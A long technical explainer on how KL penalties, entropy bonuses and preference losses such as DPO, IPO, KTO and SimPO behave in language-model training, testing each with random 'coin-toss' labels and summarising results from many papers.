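Most programs compute the estimate one token at a time. In the loss, differentiating each token's penalty separately omits another part of the gradient, because an early token affects which text comes next and therefore how much KL divergence the rest of the response adds.

Suppose the policy matches the reference model on the first token, choosing between two options with equal probability. Its next-token distribution also matches after one option, but has drifted by a KL divergence of 0.5 after the other. A token-level loss doesn't change the first token's probabilities. The gradient of the whole response's KL divergence changes the log-odds of the drifted option by $-0.1\times0.25\times0.5=-0.0125$, because choosing it less often reduces the total divergence. This second gradient is the correct one, and it can temporarily move one token off its reference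 probabilities to reduce drift elsewhere. At the reference model itself, no branch has drifted and both gradients are zero.

Tang and Munos measured the effect by training an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, a task with a large initial KL divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL divergence, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster. A token-level loss using the k3 estimator barely reduced it.

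### The experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators*

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3, but not k2, in both placements on real language models. They first checked the gradients in a small model of binary sequences whose exact gradients they could compute, using 200 trials of 1,000 sequences. Only k1 in the reward had low bias, and k3 in the reward had the most bias.

The main runs used RLOO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. They used five responses per question, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Each starting model served as its own reference. The runs covered beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and sampled every response from the current policy.

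They also trained asynchronously, with one set of machines generating responses while another updates the model, so the responses come from a policy several updates old. The runs included Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at delay settings of 5, 10 and 20, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a delay setting of 10. Beta was 0.005 in the Countdown runs.

| Placement | Current-policy training on MATH | Asynchronous training |
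|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Unstable at some beta values | Unstable |
| k3 in reward | Partial or complete collapse at every beta | Unstable |
| k3 in loss | Stable | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama training was unstable at every beta except 0.1. Qwen training was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and figure caption give conflicting results for 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed much like runs with no KL penalty, which is consistent with the k1 term having an expected gradient of zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise it adds caused the instability.

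The collapse with k3 in the reward is consistent with the calculation above, since this penalty barely resists small movements and can amplify them. It does not prove that mechanism, because the k3 estimate is also noisy in long responses and the runs were optimizing a real reward as well.

Shah and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two stable placements on two math test sets and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging results over three seeds. With Qwen at beta 0.05, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss, with average relative improvements of 6.21% on math and 19.06% on science. With Llama, the improvements were 15.94% on math and 3.65% on science. Within each placement, smaller values of beta gave better scores.

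A further experiment used the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing part of the gradient. After 150 steps at beta 0.1, k1 in the reward did best on math, and k3 in both the reward and the loss did best on science. All the versions with a correct gradient outperformed k3 in the loss alone, which is good evidence that k3 itself is not at fault.

The comparisons use the same beta for both placements, but this does not necessarily make the penalties equally strong, because the two placements penalize different divergences. A developer could tune beta separately for each. Tang and Munos plotted reward against KL divergence for their 8-billion-parameter model and found similar curves for k3 in the loss and the correct gradient at beta 0.001. Both results could be true if the two methods trade reward against KL divergence similarly but stop at different points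 on the curve. Shah and colleagues also measured the entropy and forward KL of their trained models and concluded that neither explained the gap in accuracy.

Whether a KL penalty helped depended on the setup. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on-policy to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best. In the asynchronous runs, training without a penalty was unstable, and either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it. None of the four placements has an exact gradient when the responses come from an older policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study the weighting that each variant needs in that case.

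### Adding the penalty before GRPO's normalization

Shah and colleagues' preference for k1 in the reward applies to methods that do not divide by the group's standard deviation, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO, the variant they used for Countdown. Standard GRPO does divide by it, and putting k1 in the reward can fail there.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalization, and training collapsed on all three models they tried (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B). They explain that with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO in expectation follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct response. Because this implicit objective is not linear in $p$, a penalty inside the reward distorts it instead of adding a separate KL term.

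The zero-reward test shows a second problem. If every response in a group earns the same reward, only the KL penalties differ, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels beta. At the displaced policy in the running example, the expected changes in a large group are about −0.48, +0.25 and +0.23. These are 50 times the correct pull at beta 0.1, and they would be the same size at beta 0.001. The pull also stays about this large as the policy approaches the reference model, so a step can overshoot. Groups with equal rewards are common in math training, where the policy may solve a question every time or never. No experiment yet separates this effect from the distortion that Yao and colleagues describe.

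FRPO first computes GRPO's weights from the original rewards, then subtracts beta times the sum of log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response. This preserves beta's scale and accounts for a token's effect on later text. On the 30B model, the chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in 16 attempts was 63.9% with FRPO and 51.3% with a KL penalty in the loss. On the 4B model, the KL loss penalty did better, at 46.5% against 41.1%. The evidence for FRPO over a KL loss is therefore mixed, though there is a strong case against applying the penalty before normalization.

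### How quickly the policy returns

With plain gradient steps on the logits, the pull weakens when one response has most of the probability, as in the earlier two-response example. A different update rule removes this dependence.

Rad and colleagues analyze the KL penalty under the natural gradient, which rescales updates according to how strongly they change the probabilities. They divide responses into correct and incorrect ones and write $\ell$ for the log-odds of an incorrect response. If the penalty compares only the total probability of each group with the reference model, and the reward is uninformative, then

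$$\dot\ell=-\beta\,(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}}).$$

The gap shrinks exponentially at rate beta, regardless of how likely each group is. At beta 0.1, it halves in about seven units of time, where one unit is a series of small steps whose learning rates add up to 1.

The usual KL penalty compares individual responses, which adds terms to the equation for $\ell$ because the mix within each group may also have drifted. The equations for individual responses give a simpler rule. For any two responses, the gap between the policy's log-odds and the reference model's shrinks exponentially at rate beta. In the running example, the displaced policy makes A four times as likely as C, while the reference model makes it 2.5 times as likely. With beta set to 0.1, the policy's ratio falls to about 2.97 after ten units of time.

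With an informative reward, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Incorrect responses end up less likely than under the reference model if the grader does better than chance, and more likely if it does worse, although any positive beta keeps them from taking all the probability. The policy settles exactly at the reference model only if the grader is at chance level. These results are theoretical, since Rad and colleagues ran their experiments with beta at zero. Language models also share weights between prompts and are rarely trained with the natural gradient, so the exact rates are unlikely to apply to them.

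The rate also changes if beta does. Early work on language models used a controller, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes as a feedback loop that chases a target KL divergence. At each update, it computes the relative error

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

and multiplies beta by $1+K_\beta e_t$. Under an uninformative reward, a policy near the reference model has a KL divergence below the target, so beta keeps shrinking. If $K_\beta$ is 0.1, beta halves about every 34 updates. The reference model remains a fixed point, but the restoring force fades until noise has carried the policy close to the target distance. Recipes that keep a KL term now more often use a small fixed beta.

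### Entropy bonuses

Some policy-gradient methods add a bonus for entropy, to keep the policy from concentrating on a few responses too early. With weight $\alpha$, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

This objective fails the zero-reward test unless the reference model is uniform. The gradient of the bonus with respect to the logit of response $y$ is $-\alpha\,\pi(y)\big[\log\pi(y)+H(\pi)\big]$. The reference model in the running example has an entropy of 1.030, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the expected changes to the logits of A, B and C are −0.017, +0.005 and +0.012. The bonus makes the most likely response less likely, even though every response received the same reward.

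For $N$ possible responses, a policy's entropy equals $\log N$ minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with the uniform distribution as its reference model. If the uniform distribution replaces the reference model in Rad and colleagues' equations, the log-odds between any two responses shrink toward zero at rate $\alpha$. A language model that chose uniformly among all possible tokens would produce gibberish. Maximum-entropy versions of preference training also have the uniform distribution as their target when the labels are uninformative.

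Adding a KL penalty limits the movement but does not restore the fixed point. With zero reward and both terms present, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

This is the reference distribution at temperature $1+\alpha/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.01, the probabilities of A, B and C move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.485, 0.305 and 0.211. If $\beta$ is zero, even a tiny bonus moves the policy all the way to uniform.

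The gradient of the entropy bonus also depends on how the program computes the bonus. Summing over every token in the vocabulary and differentiating the result gives the correct entropy gradient at each position. Differentiating only $-\log\pi$ for the sampled token gives a gradient that averages to zero, as k1 in the loss does. This version passes the zero-reward test on average only because it does not encourage entropy.

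## Preference losses that use a reference model

Policy-gradient methods need a score for every response. Human raters more often compare two responses and pick the better one, and a preference loss trains directly on these choices. If the loss compares the policy with a reference model and the two are identical, labels assigned by coin toss usually produce an average update of zero, regardless of where the responses came from. Real labels move the policy from the first step, and a finite set of random labels can also move it.

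### DPO's starting point

DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Solving the formula for the KL-regularized optimum for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

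The sum $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximize the probability of the observed labels. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

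Here $h$ measures how far training has shifted the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, and $\beta h$ is the margin. When the policy equals the reference model, every margin is zero, so every pair has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

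The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is the pair's weight. It starts at 1/2, falls toward 0 as the margin grows, and rises toward 1 as the margin falls further below 0. In the running example, with beta at 0.1 and A chosen over B, the first step changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.05, −0.05 and 0.

DPO does not start at a minimum of its loss on labeled data, and it shouldn't, since the labels contain information. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, study a family of losses that depend only on the margin. They require each loss to slope downward at margin zero, so that the first step favors the chosen response.

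### Coin-toss labels

If a coin flip decides which response wins, A beats B half the time and the two possible updates cancel on average. They cancel within each pair, so the responses can come from the policy, an older model or human writers. With random rewards, policy gradient updates cancel on average only when the responses come from the policy itself or a baseline removes the average reward.

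However, a coin flip must actually decide which response is labeled chosen. In preference distillation, a developer marks a stronger model's response as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected. Cai, Zhu and colleagues show in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) that the first DPO update in a linearized model is beta/2 times the average difference in features between the two sources. To test such a dataset, a developer has to swap the labels in a random half of the pairs.

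The result extends to any smooth loss $f$ of the margin $m$. Under a coin toss, the average loss for a pair is $\tfrac12[f(m)+f(-m)]$, which has zero slope at $m=0$. If $f$ is convex, this point is also a minimum. For small margins, Tang and colleagues expand the loss as

$$\mathbb E[f(\beta h)]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb E[h]+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb E[h^2].$$

The middle term rewards agreement with the labels and is zero on average when the labels are random. The last term pulls the policy toward the reference model.

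*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO), a member of the family designed to limit overfitting. IPO is a regression that moves $h$ toward a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ plays the role of beta. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5 and the loss starts at 25. Another member uses the hinge loss from SLiC, an earlier preference method, but replaces SLiC's log-probabilities with log-ratios.

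| Loss | Formula for one pair | Value at the reference model | Pull toward the reference under coin-toss labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | 0.693 | Grows with $h$, then levels off |
| IPO | $(h-1/(2\tau))^2$ | $1/(4\tau^2)$ | Proportional to $h$ |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-\beta h)$ | 1 | None until the margin exceeds 1 in size |

All three losses pass the test at the reference model, but the hinge loss is flat around it. With beta at 0.1, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of about 22,000 before the hinge loss has a gradient that reverses the change.

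DPO's pull toward the reference model is weak at small beta because it scales with beta squared. At the displaced policy from earlier sections (probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15), with all three pairs equally common, the expected logit changes are about −0.0007, +0.0002 and +0.0005. The KL penalty in the policy gradient gives changes roughly 10 to 25 times as large at the same beta.

The pull also acts only on responses in the data. Suppose every pair compares A with B. A policy that gives A, B and a third response probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92 has the same A-to-B odds as the reference model, so its margins are all zero and the loss leaves it unchanged. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that DPO and IPO control the ratio of two responses' probabilities, but not either probability itself. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues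 prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the data covers the same responses as the reference model, and give a three-response example with infinitely many optima when it does not.

Sampling pairs from the current policy removes this gap in coverage. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that the gradient of this online version of IPO is zero exactly when

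$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(p(y\succ\pi)/\tau\big),$$

where $p(y\succ\pi)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from the policy. If every comparison is a coin toss, this chance is always one half, the exponential is a constant, and the only solution is the reference model.

### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, dropped the pairs. Each training example is a single response with a label of desirable or undesirable. In the form that *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) gives, the method compares a response's log-ratio with a reference point $z_0$, the average KL divergence from the reference model:

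$$u=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z_0\right).$$

Training maximizes $\lambda_D\,\sigma(u)$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(-u)$ for undesirable ones. In practice, programs estimate $z_0$ by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, as *SLIME* (2026) describes. This estimate is zero when the policy equals the reference model.

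With coin-toss labels, the expected update at the reference model is

$$\frac{\beta}{8}\,(\lambda_D-\lambda_U)\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Equal weights make this zero on any data. If $\lambda_D$ is larger, KTO adds a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on the whole dataset, which moves the policy unless the responses came from the reference model. Developers use unequal weights to compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels. If only a tenth of the random labels are "desirable," $\lambda_D$ must be nine times $\lambda_U$ to keep the reference model a fixed point.

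Balanced weights also remove the pull back toward the reference model. Since $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=1$, the loss averaged over the random labels is the same for every policy, whatever the value of $z_0$. The policy therefore drifts under KTO with random labels, as it does under a policy gradient without a KL penalty.

### One label per pair

These results average over random labels, but most datasets have one label per pair, and training often passes over them several times. During the first pass, random labels act like sampling noise, but later passes repeat the same labels, so the noise keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

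Suppose A beats B in the only comparison between them. DPO's loss for this pair keeps falling as $h$ grows, so no finite $h$ minimizes it. With plain gradient steps of size 1 on the logits and $\beta=0.1$, $h$ passes 5 after about 57 steps and 46 after about 5,200. With IPO at $\tau=0.1$, $h$ stops growing at 5.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that informative labels have the same problem. If raters prefer one response 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favor it about half the time. In that case, DPO treats the preference as certain, and its optimum gives the other response probability zero at any beta. They argue that training a separate reward model helps because, in practice, the reward model underfits such labels and keeps the rewards finite.

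"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO and IPO on a problem with three possible responses. The labels, one per pair, rank the first response above the second and the second above the third. After 18,000 steps of Adam, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top-ranked response at every regularization strength tested. IPO stayed closer to the reference model when $\tau$ was large.

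If coin tosses decide the three pairwise labels for responses A, B and C, six of the eight possible outcomes rank the responses and two form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In a cycle, each response wins once and loses once, so DPO stays at the reference model. In the other six cases, DPO moves toward putting all the probability on whichever response the coin tosses ranked first.

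IPO limits this movement but does not prevent it. If the coin tosses rank A over B over C, IPO's optimum at $\tau=1$ gives them probabilities of 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13, respectively. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 raises A's probability to 0.98.

In larger models, the choice of loss seems to matter less than the value of beta. Tang and colleagues trained language models on a summarization task for 20,000 steps with several losses and scored them with a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model. All the losses reached a similar peak score at a similar KL divergence. The squared loss peaked at a beta of about 1, while most others, including DPO's, peaked near 10. Stopping early also limits the damage from noise, and the held-out loss can be used to decide when to stop. On held-out coin-toss labels, the expected DPO loss is lowest at the reference model, where it is 0.693.

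### Why both responses can lose probability

DPO's loss falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the probability of chosen responses.

When each response has its own logit, a DPO step on a single pair always makes the chosen response more likely. In a language model, however, tokens share parameters. The network computes a vector for the text so far, called the hidden embedding, and gets each token's logit by taking the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector, so changing the hidden embedding changes every logit.

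In a toy model where each vector is a single number, let the token vectors be 1 for "No," 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes." Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction $1-1.5=-0.5$. A step of size 1 changes the three logits by −0.5, −0.75 and +0.5. If the probabilities start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they become 0.54, 0.21 and 0.25. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 2 to about 2.6, but both tokens lose probability to "Yes."

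Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-token answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
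|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no," "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure," also "Maybe," "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |

The last case is harmless because the probability went to the same word with different spacing or capitalization. The other cases are worse, since some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. IPO gave similar results. In a larger experiment, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%.

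"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" predicts that the chosen response's probability falls more during training when the model represents the chosen and rejected responses similarly. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score measures this similarity as $a\cdot b-\lVert a\rVert^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses. Removing high-scoring pairs from the training data prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

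Cai and colleagues also found that making the two responses less alike helps. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on code problems, using correct answers from GPT-4o as the chosen responses. Its score rose from 59.73% to 63.28% when the rejected answers came from a 1-billion-parameter model instead of the starting 14-billion-parameter model. They suggest that a large model's near misses share too much with the correct answer. They did not design the experiment to test displacement, so it supports Razin and colleagues' explanation only indirectly.

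The coin-toss test cannot detect displacement, because the average update at the reference model is zero no matter how the tokens share parameters. To detect displacement in a real run, a developer has to track the probability of the chosen responses as well as the margin.

### Do the repairs keep the fixed point?

A common fix adds a supervised term to the loss that makes the chosen response more likely. If a coin toss decides the labels, the chosen response is a random member of the pair, so this term trains the model to imitate the whole dataset. When A, B and C are equally common and the term has a weight of 1, it lowers logit A by 0.167, more than three times the change from DPO's first step on a labeled pair.

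The term averages to zero if the responses are independent samples from the reference model. Removing pairs of identical responses, which a rater cannot rank, makes the average slightly nonzero. In the running example, the expected changes become −0.097, +0.039 and +0.058. Long responses are rarely identical, so the effect should be much smaller in practice.

SLiC-HF, the version of SLiC for human feedback, includes a supervised term of this kind. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists two sources for the term's target text: the supervised fine-tuning dataset, or the best-ranked of several responses from the starting model. If the ranking is random, the term's average remains zero with the second source but generally not with the first.

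Ethayarajh and colleagues use a related criterion. Their "human-aware" losses must have the same value whenever the policy equals the reference model, whichever model that is. DPO meets this condition because its loss is always 0.693 when the two are equal, but SLiC fails because its supervised term depends on the model. The condition constrains the value of the loss but not its gradient, so a supervised term on the reference model's own samples can fail it and still keep the reference model as a fixed point. In their experiments, losses that met the condition did at least as well as those that did not, but the difference was significant only for models of 13 billion parameters or more.

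DPOP, another variant, adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The penalty is zero at the reference model and never negative, so the reference model remains a fixed point.

Filtering by CHES score leaves the loss unchanged but can introduce a bias, because the score depends on which response is chosen. Pairs whose chosen response has the smaller embedding sum score higher, so the filter removes more of them. The remaining random labels then favor responses with larger sums, which are probably often the longer ones. Scoring each pair in both orders and removing it if either score is too high avoids this bias.

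### How strong the reference should be

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied beta in DPO for two models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained on 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4 and kept the checkpoint with the best validation loss. The score in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares the model's responses with its own, with a correction for length. Ranking accuracy is the share of validation pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

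| Beta | Mistral score | Mistral ranking accuracy | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best beta was 5 to 10 times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for these models. With beta below that best value, the models ranked pairs more accurately but wrote worse responses.

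Part of the reason is that the loss constrains whole responses, but the probabilities of a few tokens can still change enormously. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which stops the response, lost the most probability. This drop was larger at lower beta, and responses generally became longer. At the best beta, the Mistral model's responses were about 75% longer than before DPO. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a learned preference for length. They also tried a version without a reference model, which made responses 3.6 times as long as before training and scored 12.84. Using a stronger model as the reference helped only when it was similar enough to the model being trained.

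### Where DPO and reward maximization part ways

DPO and KL-regularized reward maximization have the same optimum in theory, but two recent papers question how far this holds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that it holds only when the optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. If $\Delta r$ is the reward difference, this requires

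$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, with a reward difference of 0.2 and a beta of 0.1. The optimal policy shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the chosen response, so the rejected response is still about 13.5 times as likely. A policy can therefore lower its DPO loss and still prefer the wrong response. Liu and colleagues' ranking accuracies suggest this is common, since the starting models preferred the rejected response in more than half of the pairs. IPO has the same limitation. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference log-odds are below $-1/(2\tau)$, even a policy with zero loss ranks the pair wrongly.

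KL-regularized reward maximization would leave the same pair in the wrong order, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so the wrong order does not show that the two methods have different optima. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum equals the optimum for the fitted reward whenever a finite best-fitting reward exists and the policy can be any distribution. Their proof does not require the policy to prefer the chosen response.

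Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO's shrinking gradient can stall training before the policy reverses a wrong preference. The problem is worse at higher beta. To reverse the 100-to-1 preference above, the margin must reach 0.46 at beta 0.1, where the pair's gradient weight is still 0.39. At beta 1, the margin must reach 4.6, where the weight is only 0.01.

Their repair adds constraints that favor the chosen response in absolute terms. A penalty that applies only when the policy prefers the rejected response would break the fixed point. In the running example, the reference model prefers A to B, so the penalty would apply only when the coin picks B, and random labels would move probability from A to B.

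A stronger objection, from *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), is that the proof of equivalence assumes the policy can be any distribution, but a language model has a limited number of parameters. So DPO fits the closest reward that the model can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset.

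In one example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$. Their probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so the reference model at $\theta=0$ is uniform and has an average reward of 2. With $\beta=10$, the KL-regularized optimum is near $\theta=-0.05$, which makes the second response the most likely and raises the average reward to about 2.017.

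If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns that the first is better. It can express this only by increasing $\theta$, which makes the second response, the best one, less likely. DPO ends near $\theta=0.1$ with an average reward of about 1.968, lower than the reference model's. More data of the same kind would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited labels.

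The result depends on the comparisons being unbalanced. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO reaches about $\theta=-0.043$, close to the correct answer. If the dataset compares the first and third responses twice as often as the first and second, and never compares the second and third, the expected update at the reference model is exactly zero. A developer could wrongly conclude from this that the dataset has no signal, even though the labels are informative.

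When preference labels are assigned by coin toss, the reference model remains a fixed point even if the policy has limited capacity, because the policy starts at the optimum. The dispute is therefore about which policy training produces when the labels are informative.

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, gives each training response an extra adjustable number that can account for the part of the reward the policy cannot represent. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. IPO (31.7%) and DPOP (32.6%) also beat DPO, although neither was designed for this problem. AuxDPO worked well in this setup, but the scores do not establish how much of DPO's shortfall came from limited capacity.

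## Preference losses without a reference model

DPO needs the reference model's log-probability for every response in the data. Some preference losses instead score each response using only the policy's own probability. This saves memory but removes the term that makes the gradients from random 50/50 labels cancel on average at the starting model.

### SimPO, CPO and ORPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token. For a response of $|y|$ tokens, their loss is

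$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

The target margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues argue that training should use the quantity that guides generation, average log-probability, which doesn't involve a reference model. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's log-ratios ranked correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

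Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed CPO for machine translation:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi(y_w\mid x).$$

The first term is DPO with a uniform reference model, whose equal probabilities cancel. Xu and colleagues prove that this term is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss whose reference model is the ideal policy that training is meant to reach. The bound therefore does not show that the policy stays near its starting checkpoint.

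ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, compares odds instead of probabilities. With $p(y)=\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)\big)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right).$$

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, starting from a pretrained model. That setting has no fine-tuned checkpoint to preserve, so failing the test matters less than it does when a developer applies ORPO to a model that has already been fine-tuned.

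### Coin-toss labels

We apply the test to SimPO by treating each response in the running example as a single token and setting $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0$. The reference model gives A a higher probability than B, so A's score starts 1.02 higher than B's. If the coin picks A, the pair's gradient weight is 0.26 and logit A rises by 0.53. If it picks B, the weight is 0.74 and logit A falls by 1.47. Under DPO, both weights would be 0.5 at this point and the two updates would cancel.

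When all three pairs are equally common, the expected changes to the logits of A, B and C are −0.40, +0.03 and +0.37. Under SimPO, labels with no preference push the two scores in a pair toward each other. The average loss is therefore lowest when all three scores are equal, so the policy moves toward a probability of one third for each.

Responses of different lengths can have equal scores but different probabilities. If A and B had one token each and C had two, C's probability would have to be the square of A's, so the probabilities at the minimum would be 0.414 each for A and B and 0.172 for C.

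With random labels, SimPO evens out the average log-probabilities of the two responses in each pair. It does not make the whole model uniform, because a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses and the loss puts no direct constraint on the rest.

The target margin does not move the minimum, because the loss subtracts the same $\gamma$ from whichever response is chosen by the coin flip. Setting $\gamma=1$ only shrinks the first expected update slightly, to −0.34, +0.03 and +0.32.

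Meng and colleagues show that DPO can be written in a similar form, with a separate margin for each pair:

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

DPO's minimum is at the reference model because this margin, unlike a fixed one, changes sign when the labels are swapped.

A developer can add length normalization or a fixed margin to DPO without losing the fixed point. Meng and colleagues tested both changes on AlpacaEval 2. With a Mistral 7B model that they had fine-tuned on chat data, length-normalized DPO scored 21.0, close to SimPO's 21.5 and well above plain DPO's 15.1. With an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned Mistral model, length-normalized DPO scored only 21.7, against 26.8 for plain DPO and 32.1 for SimPO. Adding a fixed margin to DPO made almost no difference with the first model and lowered the score with the second.

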